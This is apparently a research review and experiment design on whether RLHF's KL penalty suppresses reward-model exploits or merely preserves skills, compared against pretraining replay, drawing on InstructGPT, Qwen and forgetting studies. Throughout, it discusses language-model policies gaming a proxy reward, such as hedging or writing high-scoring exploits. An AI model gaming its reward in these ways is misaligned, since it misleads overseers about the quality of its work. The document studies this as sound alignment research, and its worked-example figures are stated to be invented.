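To equalize proxy reward, the experimenter saves checkpoints during training and compares those with the same reward model score. Gao and colleagues suggested this score as a measure of how much a policy has been optimized. They found that reinforcement learning and a simpler method, which samples many responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, looked much more alike at equal proxy scores than at equal KL distances. Matching on proxy reward shows whether the penalty changes how the policy earns a given score, but it can hide the benefit of never reaching a high score. Suppose a policy can pass a certain score only by using exploits. A penalty that blocks them then leaves no checkpoints to compare above that score, and below it both arms may use few exploits.

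Comparing policies at equal KL distance is the most misleading choice here, because the penalty works by limiting that distance. In Gao and colleagues' main experiment on the penalty, the gold score depended only on the policy's distance from its starting point, whatever the penalty coefficient β. A comparison at equal distance would therefore have shown no effect of the penalty, even though the penalized policies stopped at shorter distances. Gao and colleagues warned that this result could be sensitive to their training settings.

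Replay creates another problem for this rule. Gao and colleagues note that a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases the KL distance without affecting either score. Replay may cause many such changes, so a replay arm could reach the same distance with much less reward learning. In the work that Lambert describes, distance explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Unless replay breaks that link, matching arms on distance could also remove the differences in forgetting that the experiment needs.

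It seems best to compare the arms mainly at equal training steps, and also at equal proxy reward to check whether the KL penalty merely delays reward gaming. Both comparisons can use the same runs if the experimenter saves enough checkpoints.

### Why one value of β and one of γ are not enough

A single β may be too weak to affect exploits or so strong that the policy learns nothing, and the right range varies between models. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* tests six values from 0 to 0.2 and chooses 0.01 for Pythia 1B but 0.1 for Qwen2.5 1.5B. A researcher who fixed β at 0.01 for both could easily conclude that the penalty works in one model family and not in the other.

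Sweeping both coefficients produces curves instead of single results. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025), for example, varies the KL coefficient for two training algorithms and plots the final reward against the KL distance. In our experiment, the most informative curve for replay would plot gaming against γ. If skills recover as γ rises while gaming stays flat, replay is working as a control. If gaming keeps falling after skills have fully recovered, replay is probably affecting exploits directly.

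A sweep of β can also produce a KL-penalty policy that has kept as much skill as the replay policy. Any difference in gaming between the two is then hard to attribute to the measured skills. If no value of β preserves as much skill as replay does, and the KL-penalty policy still games the reward less, the evidence for suppression is stronger.

A full grid of five β values, four γ values and five random seeds would take 100 training runs. It would take fewer runs to sweep each coefficient with the other at zero, then run the four arms with several seeds at the chosen values. The experimenter should choose γ from the skill scores alone, because seeing the gaming rates first would make it easy to pick whichever result looked best.

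### How to read the possible results

| Result | What it means |
|---|---|
| Replay keeps the skills, gaming persists, and the KL penalty reduces gaming | The penalty probably suppresses exploits by some route other than keeping skills |
| Replay keeps the skills and also reduces gaming | Either replay does more than preserve skills, or forgetting was feeding the gaming |
| Replay fails to keep the skills | The experiment has not tested the retention explanation |
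| The arm with neither term forgets nothing | Retention has nothing to explain, and replay has nothing to control for |
| The KL penalty reduces gaming only by reducing all learning | There is no selective suppression, and stopping earlier might do as well |
| Replay keeps the skills, and the KL penalty does not reduce gaming | There is no suppression to explain at the values of β tested |

The actual results could fall between these rows. For example, replay might remove a third of the gaming and the penalty nearly all of it. Retention could then explain part of the penalty's effect, but we would need more than these four arms to tell whether replay reduced gaming by preserving skills or through the pretraining text itself.

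Many published results cover only part of a row. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against a language-model judge, with KL coefficients from 0 to 0.1, and finds similar reward hacking at every value. This matches the second half of the last row, but the experiment has no replay arm, so it doesn't test the first half.

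### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. The skill score is the average score across the tests, and the gaming rate is the share of 1,000 new prompts on which the policy writes a high-scoring exploit. The starting model's skill score was 72.

| Arm | Skill score | Gaming rate |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60 | 40% |
| Replay only | 70 | 38% |
| KL only | 66 | 12% |
| Both | 71 | 11% |

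Training without either term lowered skill by 12 points, so there is some forgetting to prevent. Replay recovered 10 of those points, or 83%, which passes the 80% check.

Each term's average effect is the mean of its effects without and with the other term. For gaming, replay's effects are 38 − 40 = −2 points and 11 − 12 = −1 point, which average −1.5. The KL penalty's effects are 12 − 40 = −28 and 11 − 38 = −27, which average −27.5. For skill, the same calculation gives +7.5 points for replay and +3.5 for the penalty. Replay adds 10 points of skill without the penalty but only 5 with it, so the two terms overlap in what they preserve.

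By a rough calculation, retention would account for only about 1.2 points of the penalty's 28-point effect on gaming here. Replay preserved 10 points of skill and reduced gaming by 2 points, or 0.2 points of gaming for each point of skill, and the penalty preserved 6 points of skill. This assumes that the relationship is linear and that replay and the penalty preserved the same kinds of skill, but the estimate would have to be too low by a factor of more than twenty for retention to explain the whole effect.

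### Less gaming or less learning

We still need to know whether the penalty in this example suppressed exploits in particular or just slowed all learning. To find out, we can look at the share of high-scoring responses that are exploits.

Suppose 80% of the responses in the arm with neither term earn a high score. Since 40% of all its responses are exploits, half of its high-scoring responses are exploits. Now suppose 12% of all responses in the KL-only arm are exploits. If 24% of its responses earn a high score, half of those are still exploits, and the penalty has reduced honest successes just as much as exploits. If 72% earn a high score at the same gaming rate, only a sixth of those are exploits, which is good evidence of selective suppression.

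Li and colleagues use this kind of share in a tiny transformer that learns single-digit multiplication from a grader that accepts certain wrong answers. They calculate the share for each prompt and then average, because pooling the prompts can be misleading. For example, exploits might make up 10% of the high-scoring responses on one prompt and 50% on another. If the policy at first earns a high score 80% of the time on the first prompt and 20% on the second, the pooled share is 18%. If training raises both success rates to 100%, the pooled share rises to 30%, although the share within each prompt has not changed. Estimating the share for each prompt requires several responses per prompt.

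When the reward is only 0 or 1, an exploit and a correct answer score the same, so the best policy under a KL penalty keeps the same ratio of exploits to correct answers as the reference model. The penalty can then produce a smaller share of exploits than unpenalized training only if unpenalized training would have raised that share. In one of Li and colleagues' settings, training without a penalty lowered the share, and adding a penalty with β = 0.3 undid that improvement and reduced true accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. With a learned reward model, exploits can score higher than honest answers, so there is more exploitation for the penalty to suppress.

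### How sure we can be that gaming persists

In the worked example, the gaming rates of 40% and 38% look almost the same, but 1,000 prompts per arm can't establish that they are. Treating the two sets of responses as independent, the 95% interval for the difference is

1.96 × √( 0.40 × 0.60 / 1,000 + 0.38 × 0.62 / 1,000 ) ≈ 0.043

or about ±4.3 points. Replay could have reduced gaming by as much as 6.3 points or increased it by 2.3. A difference that isn't statistically significant is therefore not enough to show that gaming persists. The experimenter has to decide in advance how large a reduction would count as meaningful, then show that the data rule it out.

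The example passes if that margin is 10 points but is inconclusive if it is 5. Settling the 5-point case would take about 2,000 prompts per arm if the observed rates stayed the same. An experimenter who set the margin after seeing the data could therefore choose the conclusion.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* is a good example of how to show that a difference is small. It compares a code model trained on tests with known gaps against one trained on harder tests, using a margin of 1.5 percentage points that was registered before the relevant data existed. The model trained on harder tests finished 0.20 points ahead on held-out tests, with a one-sided 95% upper bound of 0.75 points. Because that bound is within the margin, the result supports the conclusion that the gaps made little difference in that setting, which is stronger than failing to find a difference.

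Comparing the replay-only arm with the arm that has neither replay nor a KL penalty is a better test of whether gaming persists than averaging the effect of replay across all four arms. Half of that average comes from the arms with a KL penalty, where gaming is already down to about 12% and replay has little left to reduce. The average does have a narrower interval, about ±2.6 points, because it uses more data. This would put the largest plausible reduction at 4.1 points, inside the 5-point margin.

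These intervals account only for the choice of prompts. Training the same arm again with a different random seed can give a very different policy, and testing one policy on more prompts doesn't reduce that uncertainty. Li and colleagues trained ten seeds in one setting, and the average share of rewarded responses that were exploits ranged from 2% to 56%. If gaming rates in our example had a standard deviation of only 5 points between seeds, the interval for the difference between two single runs would be about ±14 points. Ten seeds per arm would narrow it to about ±5 points, still too wide to confirm that the difference is within a 5-point margin when the observed difference is 2 points. The 28-point effect of the penalty would be clear with far fewer runs, so most of the runs in this experiment are needed to show that replay does not reduce gaming.

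## InstructGPT: replay and the KL penalty varied separately

The 2022 InstructGPT study introduced pretraining replay to RLHF and is the closest published work to the four-arm experiment. Ouyang and colleagues varied the replay coefficient γ, and they varied the KL coefficient β both with and without replay. With replay on, human ratings were poor when β was zero. This is some evidence that the penalty does more than preserve skills, but the researchers did not report reward exploits or skill measurements for those runs.

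### The training set-up

Before reinforcement learning, the team trained GPT-3 on the contractors' example answers for two epochs (passes through the data), with 10% pretraining data mixed in. The resulting model was both the starting policy and the reference model for the KL penalty, so even the runs without replay began from a model recently trained on some pretraining text. The team also tried starting models with no pretraining data and with 50%. The 10% version stood out in human ratings, although the final policies didn't seem very sensitive to the choice.

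Training then ran for 256,000 episodes, where an episode is one prompt, one response and one score. There were about 31,000 different prompts, so each came up roughly eight times. The policies had 1.3 billion, 6 billion or 175 billion parameters, and all trained against the same 6-billion-parameter reward model. For every episode, the training code also drew eight examples at random from GPT-3's pretraining data, or about two million over the whole run.

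The default coefficients were β = 0.02 and γ = 27.8, which aren't on the same scale.

The reward model's scale gives a sense of how strong β = 0.02 is. The difference between two responses' scores is the predicted log odds that a contractor would prefer one to the other, so a one-point lead corresponds to a preference of about 73%. Suppose the policy writes a hedged answer of 100 tokens and gives each token twice the probability that the reference model does. The penalty is 0.02 × 100 × log 2, or about 1.4 points. The hedged answer still earns more total reward than an answer with no penalty if the predicted preference for it is greater than four to one. At β = 2, the penalty would be about 139 points, which no realistic score could offset.

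### Benchmark scores with and without replay

InstructGPT mainly compares PPO, which had only the KL penalty, with PPO-ptx, which had both the penalty and replay. Both used β = 0.02. The table gives the 175-billion-parameter models' scores on the two reading comprehension tests, SQuADv2 and DROP, and on French-to-English translation. Few-shot prompts contain worked examples of the task, unlike zero-shot prompts.

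| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning | PPO | PPO-ptx | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, few-shot | 69.75 | 65.90 | 51.95 | 69.93 | 101% |
| DROP, few-shot | 35.27 | 35.85 | 27.78 | 33.34 | 74% |
| French to English, few-shot | 39.93 | 35.07 | 26.58 | 36.76 | 76% |
| SQuADv2, zero-shot | 64.30 | 57.67 | 43.68 | 59.85 | 78% |
| DROP, zero-shot | 27.53 | 15.79 | 13.08 | 15.23 | 15% |
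| French to English, zero-shot | 38.92 | 36.90 | 24.16 | 34.28 | 69% |

The last column is the gain from PPO to PPO-ptx divided by the drop from GPT-3 to PPO. The supervised fine-tuning column is for a separate model trained on the example answers for 16 epochs, so it is only a rough guide to what the policy could do before reinforcement learning.

With few-shot prompts, PPO lost about 18 points on SQuADv2, and replay recovered all of them. On DROP and translation, replay recovered about three quarters of the loss, which would narrowly miss an 80% pass mark. The KL penalty was on throughout, so at its default strength it still allowed a lot of forgetting. The table can't show how much worse the forgetting would have been without the penalty.

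Replay recovered very little on zero-shot DROP. Most of the loss may have been a change of style that came from supervised fine-tuning, leaving little forgetting for replay to prevent during reinforcement learning. Before any reinforcement learning, the supervised model scored almost 12 points below GPT-3 with zero-shot prompts, but slightly above it when the prompt included four worked passages. It had evidently kept the ability to find answers and had probably started giving them in a different form. DROP scores an answer by how closely its words match a short target, so if the target is "1932", the reply "The bridge opened in 1932" gets less than half marks.

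The prompt format mattered even more in the smaller models. On zero-shot SQuADv2, the 6-billion-parameter policy scored 47.4 without replay and 47.2 with it, compared with 58.7 for GPT-3 at that size. With few-shot prompts, replay raised the score from 52.3 to 63.8, slightly above GPT-3's 62.3. An experimenter who tested only one format would conclude either that replay had failed as a control or that it had worked perfectly, depending on the format.

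HellaSwag is a multiple-choice test, so it is less sensitive to style. With few-shot prompts, GPT-3 got 79.1% of the questions right, PPO 75.9% and PPO-ptx 82.0%. PPO did score lower than GPT-3, but the drop was much smaller than on SQuADv2 and translation, so part of those larger drops may have come from changes in how the policy wrote its answers. With replay, the policy scored higher than GPT-3, so replay did more than preserve an existing skill.

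Replay restored some of GPT-3's other tendencies too. CrowS-Pairs and Winogender are bias tests that compare the probabilities a model gives to two versions of a sentence, for example one with "he" and one with "she". Ouyang and colleagues measured how evenly each model split its probability, where 1 means no preference. Without any added instruction, the largest models scored as follows:

| Test | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
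|---|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs | 0.410 | 0.326 | 0.413 |
| Winogender | 0.735 | 0.618 | 0.737 |

The match between GPT-3 and PPO-ptx was about as close at the other two sizes. The test sentences resemble ordinary pretraining text, so an effect from replay is unsurprising. But an even split between two pronouns isn't a skill the way reading comprehension is. Replay seems to have moved the policy's predictions of ordinary text in general back towards GPT-3's.

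Replay could also be harmful. The researchers warned that it may make undesirable behaviours more likely if the pretraining data contains them. At every model size, the share of true answers on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, was lower with replay. The same could happen with hedging.

### Raising γ and raising β

The benchmark table shows replay at a single strength. To see how much replay was needed, the team trained 1.3-billion-parameter policies with a range of values of γ. Performance on SQuADv2 and DROP recovered when γ was 20 or higher. The reward model's score on held-out prompts fell as γ rose, but the drop was small at values just high enough to restore the benchmarks. The team settled on 27.8, which also worked for the larger models. Human ratings hardly depended on the exact value of γ.

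They then set γ to zero and raised β, again at 1.3 billion parameters. Even at β = 2, 100 times the default, neither benchmark fully recovered, and the reward model's score fell sharply. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the company's announcement of InstructGPT, mentions the same comparison in a footnote, which says that mixing in pretraining data was more effective than increasing the KL coefficient.

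The reference model in this sweep was pretrained GPT-3, not the fine-tuned starting policy. The policy therefore already differed from the reference when training began, and a strong penalty would have pulled it back towards GPT-3, undoing some of the fine-tuning. This probably caused at least part of the fall in reward.

On the other hand, using GPT-3 as the reference should have helped the KL penalty restore the benchmark scores, because the team wanted to get back to GPT-3's scores, but the penalty still failed. A likely reason is that a policy can answer customers' requests much as GPT-3 would without recovering everything it has lost on reading comprehension. 256,000 episodes may also have been too few to bring the policy back to GPT-3's behavior. The team got similar results with the starting policy as the reference, so the choice of reference doesn't explain the whole failure.

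Ouyang and colleagues concluded that the pretraining data distribution is critical for fixing the losses. This seems plausible, but their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the data. Replay differs from the penalty in both the text it uses and the direction of its KL divergence. A KL penalty computed on pretraining documents, much like the one Marek and colleagues used in supervised training, would separate these two differences.

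The penalty's weakness may also be specific to InstructGPT. *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) reports that with Alibaba's reward model and a β of 0.04, the penalty was enough to counter the alignment tax on reading comprehension and common-sense tests, but not on code or mathematics.

### How much replay, and for how long

The strength of replay depends on γ, and its accuracy depends on the number of pretraining examples in each update. Ouyang and colleagues chose eight per episode as a compromise. In preliminary experiments with the same γ, using 32 examples per episode gave better human ratings but made training several times slower.

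The improvement in ratings is a little surprising, since changing γ had hardly affected them. One explanation is noise in the replay gradient. The training code multiplies this gradient by 27.8 and adds it to the reward gradient, so random error in it disturbs everything the policy is learning. Four times as many examples would halve that error. If this is right, the ratings improved because the updates were less noisy, not because the policy remembered more. An experiment that uses replay as a control should therefore use the same number of pretraining examples in every arm with replay, or a difference in noise could be mistaken for an effect on reward gaming.

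Replay also didn't prevent forgetting permanently. The team doubled the 1.3-billion-parameter model's training to 512,000 episodes, using both replay and the KL penalty, with three random seeds. The policies outperformed GPT-3 on DROP and SQuADv2 early in training but scored slightly below it by the end. Overoptimization also tends to appear late in training, so skill tests from an early checkpoint can't show that a policy still had its skills when it began to exploit the reward. To show that, the experimenter has to measure skills and reward exploitation at the same checkpoint.

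The InstructGPT team had little reason to train for that long anyway, because they found no benefit beyond 256,000 episodes at this size.

### Removing the penalty while replay continues

The most relevant result for the control argument is in a short paragraph of InstructGPT's appendix. Ouyang and colleagues kept replay on, varied the KL coefficient β, and had people rate the policies' responses from 1 to 7. Ratings were best when β was around 0.01 to 0.02, and poor when it was 0 or 2.

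At β = 2, the penalty was probably too strong for the policy to learn much from the reward.

At β = 0, the policy was free to learn and replay was still running, so the change in ratings needs another explanation. Forgetting of benchmark skills doesn't explain it very well. Replay had preserved most of those skills under the default penalty, and the ratings don't seem to depend on them much. The largest PPO model without replay lost about 18 points on few-shot SQuADv2, yet Ouyang and colleagues found that adding replay made no large difference to which responses contractors preferred. If removing the penalty had caused a similar amount of forgetting, the ratings should hardly have changed.

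So the penalty probably did something that replay couldn't. The obvious candidate is limiting overoptimization of the reward model, the team's stated reason for including it. On this reading, without the penalty the policy kept raising its score in ways that people didn't like, even though replay was protecting its older skills. This is what we would expect if the penalty suppresses exploits.

### Why the ratings are not enough

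A low human rating can have causes other than gaming the reward model. People might give a response a low score because it is padded with caveats, but also because it is garbled, repetitive or off topic. To identify gaming, we would also need the reward model's scores for the same policies, but the team reported only human ratings for this sweep. If the policy trained at β = 0 had a higher proxy reward than the one trained at β = 0.02 and a lower human rating, that would be good evidence of overoptimization. If both were lower, something had probably gone wrong with the training itself.

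Ratings can also miss gaming, because contractors who like hedged answers may rate a hedging policy highly. The instructions for InstructGPT's final evaluations partly guarded against this by telling raters that a helpful answer isn't long or rambling, and that a response to a question with a false premise shouldn't say the matter is unclear. The appendix doesn't mention whether the raters in the β sweep had the same instructions.

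The 175-billion-parameter model still hedged under the default settings, which included both the KL penalty and replay, as its evasive answer about the cannonball and the pumpkin shows. The researchers chose that example by hand to illustrate a weakness and didn't count hedged answers in any arm, so we can't tell from it whether the penalty reduced hedging.

Another possible explanation is that training at β = 0 was unstable. Replay seemed to make InstructGPT's training less sensitive to the learning rate, which is some evidence against this. But a learning rate that suits β = 0.02 may still be too high for β = 0.

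Later experiments suggest that removing the penalty alone doesn't ruin PPO. *(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024) describes language models trained using PPO with β = 0 to combine N numbers to reach a target K. Performance improved steadily when the reward came from checking the answer. With a learned reward model, it improved for the first 2,500 steps and then fell below its starting level, as the policy began to write responses unlike any in the reward model's training data.

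*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports a similar contrast. PPO without a KL penalty was vulnerable to reward hacking with an ordinary reward model, but not with one fine-tuned to be pessimistic, so that it wouldn't overrate unfamiliar responses. In both studies, the successful and failed runs all lacked the penalty and differed only in the reward. This makes exploits a more likely explanation than instability for InstructGPT's poor ratings at β = 0. The evidence is still indirect, because the models, tasks and training settings differed from InstructGPT's.

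The puzzle experiments also suggest that even when reward exploits cause a policy to fail without the KL penalty, adding the penalty may do little to help. With the learned reward model, a strong penalty stopped the policy from learning and a weak one didn't prevent the decline.

### Skills that pretraining text does not protect

InstructGPT's appendix gives no benchmark scores for the sweep of β with replay on, so we don't know whether γ = 27.8 was still enough to preserve skills without the KL penalty. The policy could move further from its starting point once the penalty was removed, and the same amount of replay might then have preserved less.

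This gap may not matter much for reading comprehension, since the human ratings were insensitive to that skill. But the ratings must depend on other skills, such as understanding an instruction, staying on topic and writing a coherent answer of reasonable length. The policy learned much of this from the contractors' example answers. Pretraining documents contain few such texts, so replaying them may do little to protect what the policy learned in fine-tuning.

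The KL penalty does protect the assistant behavior learned in fine-tuning, because the reference model has had the same fine-tuning and the penalty applies to the policy's responses as an assistant. InstructGPT's results therefore don't rule out one version of the retention explanation, that without the penalty the policy may have forgotten how to be a good assistant even though replay preserved its ability to predict ordinary text. A test of this explanation would have to replay the example answers as well as the pretraining data, or at least measure how well each policy follows simple instructions on which the reward model is reliable.

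### The missing arm

None of the runs that Ouyang and colleagues describe had both terms off. The other three arms exist, but with different measurements:

| Arm | Settings | Skill benchmarks | Human ratings | Rate of exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL only | β = 0.02, γ = 0 | Reported | Reported | Not measured |
| Both | β = 0.02, γ = 27.8 | Reported | Reported | Not measured |
| Replay only | β = 0, replay on | Not reported | Reported | Not measured |
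| Neither | β = 0, γ = 0 | No run | No run | No run |

The sweep of β without replay comes close to the missing arm. Its values were evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, which can't include zero, but the plotted range goes down to about 0.0001. At that strength, the 100-token hedged answer from earlier would lose less than a hundredth of a point of reward, so the penalty is practically zero. The team measured benchmark scores and the reward model's score in this sweep but reported no human ratings.

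Without ratings for a policy trained with neither replay nor the KL penalty, we can't tell what replay contributed once the penalty was gone. If that policy had been rated as poorly as the replay-only policy, replay would have done nothing about whatever went wrong. If it had been rated much worse, replay would have solved part of the problem, and forgetting, noise or some direct effect of the pretraining text could have been involved.

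Filling this gap would have taken little extra work. The team had already trained a policy with replay and no KL penalty, so they needed only its benchmark and reward model scores. They could have completed the four arms with one more run, with both coefficients at zero, rated by the same people. Someone would still have had to count the reward exploits.

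## Studies of forgetting: when replay and KL penalties preserve skills

Replay and the KL penalty can both reduce forgetting, but how much they help depends on the model, the reward and the skill. In some training runs, the model forgets almost nothing even without either. The studies measured skills and usually reward, but they didn't count exploits, so they provide evidence only about retention. They are most useful for choosing a setting where the model would lose skills without replay.

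### Replay and weight averaging on OpenLLaMA-3B

Few developers publish their pretraining data, which makes replay hard to study. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* used OpenLLaMA-3B, whose pretraining corpus is public. The researchers fine-tuned it on chatbot conversations and then ran RLHF on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension kept getting worse, while common-sense question answering improved at first and then declined.

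The researchers compared several remedies with weight averaging, which sets each network weight to a mixture of its values before and after RLHF. For replay, they added 0.25 to 4 times as much pretraining text as RLHF data. The RLHF data totaled 400 million tokens, so the largest replay run used 1.6 billion tokens from a corpus of 1.2 trillion. Replay gave a better trade-off between reward and skill than averaging on reading comprehension, but a worse one on common sense and translation.

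The paper suggests that replay covered too little of the corpus. Even 1.6 billion tokens is about 0.13% of it (the paper gives 0.03%, which matches 400 million tokens), so the replayed data may contain very little text that exercises a particular ability.

That may be part of the answer, but replaying a tiny sample of the pretraining data can be enough to limit forgetting. Marek and colleagues pretrained a 205-million-parameter model on 30 billion tokens of web text, then fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematics. By default, their replay batches were a quarter the size of the mathematics batches. By a rough calculation, each pass through the mathematics used about 2.5 million tokens of replay, or less than 0.01% of the pretraining data, and the model still forgot very little.

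They also multiplied the replay loss by ten, whereas the OpenLLaMA experiment increased the weight of replay only by adding more text, so replay in that experiment may have been too weak. But Marek and colleagues measured forgetting by the average loss on pretraining text, which might not reveal that a model had lost a rare ability.

Weight averaging would make a poor control, though it may be the better remedy for forgetting. It moves all of the policy's behaviour back towards the starting model, including any hedging the policy has learned, so we expect it to reduce exploits directly.

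The OpenLLaMA experiments can't show whether any of the remedies suppressed reward exploits, because they measure alignment by reward-model score. If a KL penalty lowers that score, it may have blocked either useful learning or exploits. The researchers used a separate judge, GPT-4, to test a version of weight averaging that mixes different layers in different proportions. Applied to Zephyr-7B-β, a chat model, this method raised the win rate from 8.1% to 9.3% and the reading comprehension score from 37.5 to 38.9. They didn't repeat this check with replay or with different KL penalties.

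### Different algorithms for replay and the penalty

The replay and KL penalty experiments in this study also appear to have used different training algorithms. The penalty experiments used PPO. The replay experiments used rejection-sampling fine-tuning, according to the appendix on implementation, although a sentence in the main text could be read to mean that both used PPO.

In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the model writes 32 responses to each prompt, the reward model picks the best one, and the model trains to imitate it. The researchers first ran this process until the reward levelled off, saving the selected responses. To test a remedy, they trained a fresh copy of the starting model on those responses with the remedy added. The replay runs were therefore supervised training on a fixed set of responses, so we can't compare their results directly with those of the penalty.

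The penalty had coefficients of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, and weight averaging preserved more skill than the penalty did for the same reward.

### Collapse when the penalty is weak

The study had no run without a KL penalty, because PPO failed when the penalty coefficient β was below 0.05. The policy suddenly began refusing to answer questions or writing incomplete sentences, and its reward fell. The researchers saw this pattern across more than 20 runs. Between 0.05 and 0.3, a smaller β gave a higher final reward, as the theory predicts.

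A policy that exploits its reward model should get high reward, so these collapses weren't reward exploits. The more likely cause was PPO's critic, a network that predicts how much reward a response will earn. In the training records the researchers examined, the critic's error rose sharply before or during the collapse. When they went back three iterations and restarted with a fresh critic, the policy reached a much higher reward, although it usually collapsed again within 10 to 20 iterations.

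This makes instability a more plausible explanation for the poor human ratings of InstructGPT's policy without a KL penalty, since people would also give broken sentences low ratings. The *(N,K)-Puzzle* runs that trained well without a penalty used a program to check answers, whereas the OpenLLaMA and InstructGPT runs used a learned reward.

An experimenter should therefore check that the replay-only policy is still working normally before counting its exploits. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) recommend tracking response length, how predictable the text is to the model, and the KL distance from the fine-tuned model. They found these more informative about stability than the reward.

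Zheng and colleagues concluded that constraining how the policy changes is the key to successful PPO training. They combined the best settings into a variant called PPO-max and tested it on models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Like Ziegler and colleagues, they justify the KL penalty as a way to keep responses varied and to deal with the limits of the reward model. They don't list preserving skills as a reason, and according to *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, they followed InstructGPT in using replay for that.

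### Why the penalty was enough for Qwen

InstructGPT's KL penalty did not fully restore reading comprehension at any strength tested. According to the *Qwen Technical Report*, however, Alibaba's KL penalty was enough to preserve skills outside code and mathematics. The report covers this in one paragraph without scores and limits the claim to Alibaba's own reward model.

That reward model may explain the difference. If it gave higher scores to responses close to those the fine-tuned policy already produced, training would have changed the policy less and caused less forgetting.

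Qwen's pretraining may also have helped, since it included high-quality instruction data. GPT-3 may have had to change more to become an assistant.

The learning rate is another possible explanation. Qwen's policy trained at 10⁻⁶, while InstructGPT's runs without replay diverged at rates above about eight times that. Marek and colleagues found that a lower learning rate reduced forgetting when they trained small models to the same loss on a new language, although it took proportionally more steps. A policy that trains slowly and stops early would forget even less, but it would also learn less from the reward.

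We can infer little from the difference in β. Qwen's value of 0.04 was twice InstructGPT's default, but Qwen's developers normalized the reward during training, so the two coefficients aren't on the same scale. The two teams may also have judged success by different standards. InstructGPT's researchers wanted to recover pretrained GPT-3's scores, and Qwen's developers don't say which model they compared against.

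The exception for code and mathematics matters for the control experiment. One wrong token can ruin a program or a calculation, so these skills may suffer from changes that hardly affect reading comprehension. If the experimenter tests only reading comprehension, the KL penalty may seem to preserve as much skill as replay even if it preserves less.

Qwen's developers also used replay and found its coefficient difficult to set. Replay needed much more pretraining data than PPO data to be effective. If the coefficient was too small, replay barely reduced the alignment tax, and if the coefficient was too large, replay badly impeded learning from the reward model.

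Too much replay could therefore reduce gaming just by preventing the policy from learning. To avoid this, the experimenter should use the smallest γ that passes the skill check and confirm that the replay-only policy still earns a high proxy reward.

Alibaba also had people rank responses to 300 Chinese instructions. The raters clearly preferred the 14-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to the version with only supervised fine-tuning, which suggests that reward gaming hadn't cancelled out the benefits of RLHF. But they didn't compare models trained with different KL penalties or amounts of replay, so we can't tell which of the two was responsible.

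### Model size and spare capacity

Some models don't seem to need replay. Bai and colleagues' larger models at Anthropic, with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters, improved on nearly every benchmark without it. *Retaining by Doing* cites this work as evidence that RLHF causes forgetting, but the work supports that claim only for the small models.

One possible reason is spare capacity, which small models trained on a lot of text tend to lack. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a language model can store about two to four bits per parameter, but developers train some small models on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter because small models are cheap to run.

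To test how model size affects forgetting, the researchers pretrained several models on English until they all had the same loss, then fine-tuned them on Spanish. The larger models forgot less. In a similar experiment with mathematics, replay reduced forgetting much more than increasing model size did.

Most of these models had at most 46 million parameters, and all training was supervised, so the explanation may not apply to Anthropic's results. It also doesn't fit InstructGPT very well. The largest InstructGPT model had 175 billion parameters and should have had the most spare capacity of the three, yet PPO without replay lowered its SQuADv2 score by 18 points.

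An experimenter therefore can't predict from size alone whether a model will forget. The choice of skill tests probably matters too, since the same InstructGPT model lost only about 3 points on HellaSwag.

### Replay text that the model writes itself

When the pretraining data isn't available, a model can generate its own replay text. Marek and colleagues prompted Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with only the marker that begins a document. Although the model was trained as a chat assistant, it generated text that looked like pretraining data, including the start of a medical paper, an article about Cinderella and some Python code.

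In the Verilog experiment, penalizing changes in the model's predictions worked as well on the self-written text as on the substitute pretraining data. Ordinary next-token training on the self-written text worked less well, probably because it learns from one sampled token at a time, which makes its updates noisier.

Replaying self-generated examples also prevented forgetting when a model learned several tasks in turn. A model with two million parameters learned to add numbers, reverse digits, sort digits and do modular addition. With standard training, it forgot the earlier tasks each time it learned a new one. It retained all the tasks when it also trained on examples of the earlier ones generated by a frozen copy of itself.

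*Jupiter-N Technical Report* (Drayson, 2026) describes a much larger example, a 120-billion-parameter model adapted from NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super. The new training covered Welsh, British culture and work in a computer terminal. About 22% of the training examples came from the original model, including its answers to chat prompts.

Jupiter-N scored 52.7% on a test of terminal tasks, up from 43.6% for Nemotron. Its score on grade-school mathematics barely changed, at 94.0%, compared with 93.6% for Nemotron. These results compare Jupiter-N only with the original model, so they don't show how much of the retention came from replay. Drayson also fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and might have caused little forgetting even without replay.

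In the control experiment, replaying the original model's answers to chat prompts could reduce hedging directly, because it teaches the policy to keep answering as it did before. Documents that the model writes without a prompt are less likely to have this effect. They should come from the frozen starting model, because text from the policy during training could contain the habits the experiment is meant to measure.

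### Reinforcement learning that forgets little

More recent work suggests that reinforcement learning often causes little forgetting in the first place. *Retaining by Doing* compared it with supervised fine-tuning on two Llama 3 models and two Qwen 2.5 models, with between 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained each model separately on three tasks:

- IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit.
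- MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.
- Countdown, in which the model combines a list of numbers to reach a target.

After each run, they tested the model on the other two tasks, on competition mathematics and on two sets of safety prompts.

The reinforcement learning used GRPO, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The supervised models imitated correct answers from a larger Llama model. The table gives results in percentage points for the two largest models. "Gain" is the improvement on the trained task, and "drop" is the average loss on the other tasks, so a negative drop is an improvement.

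| Model | Trained task | Supervised gain | Supervised drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
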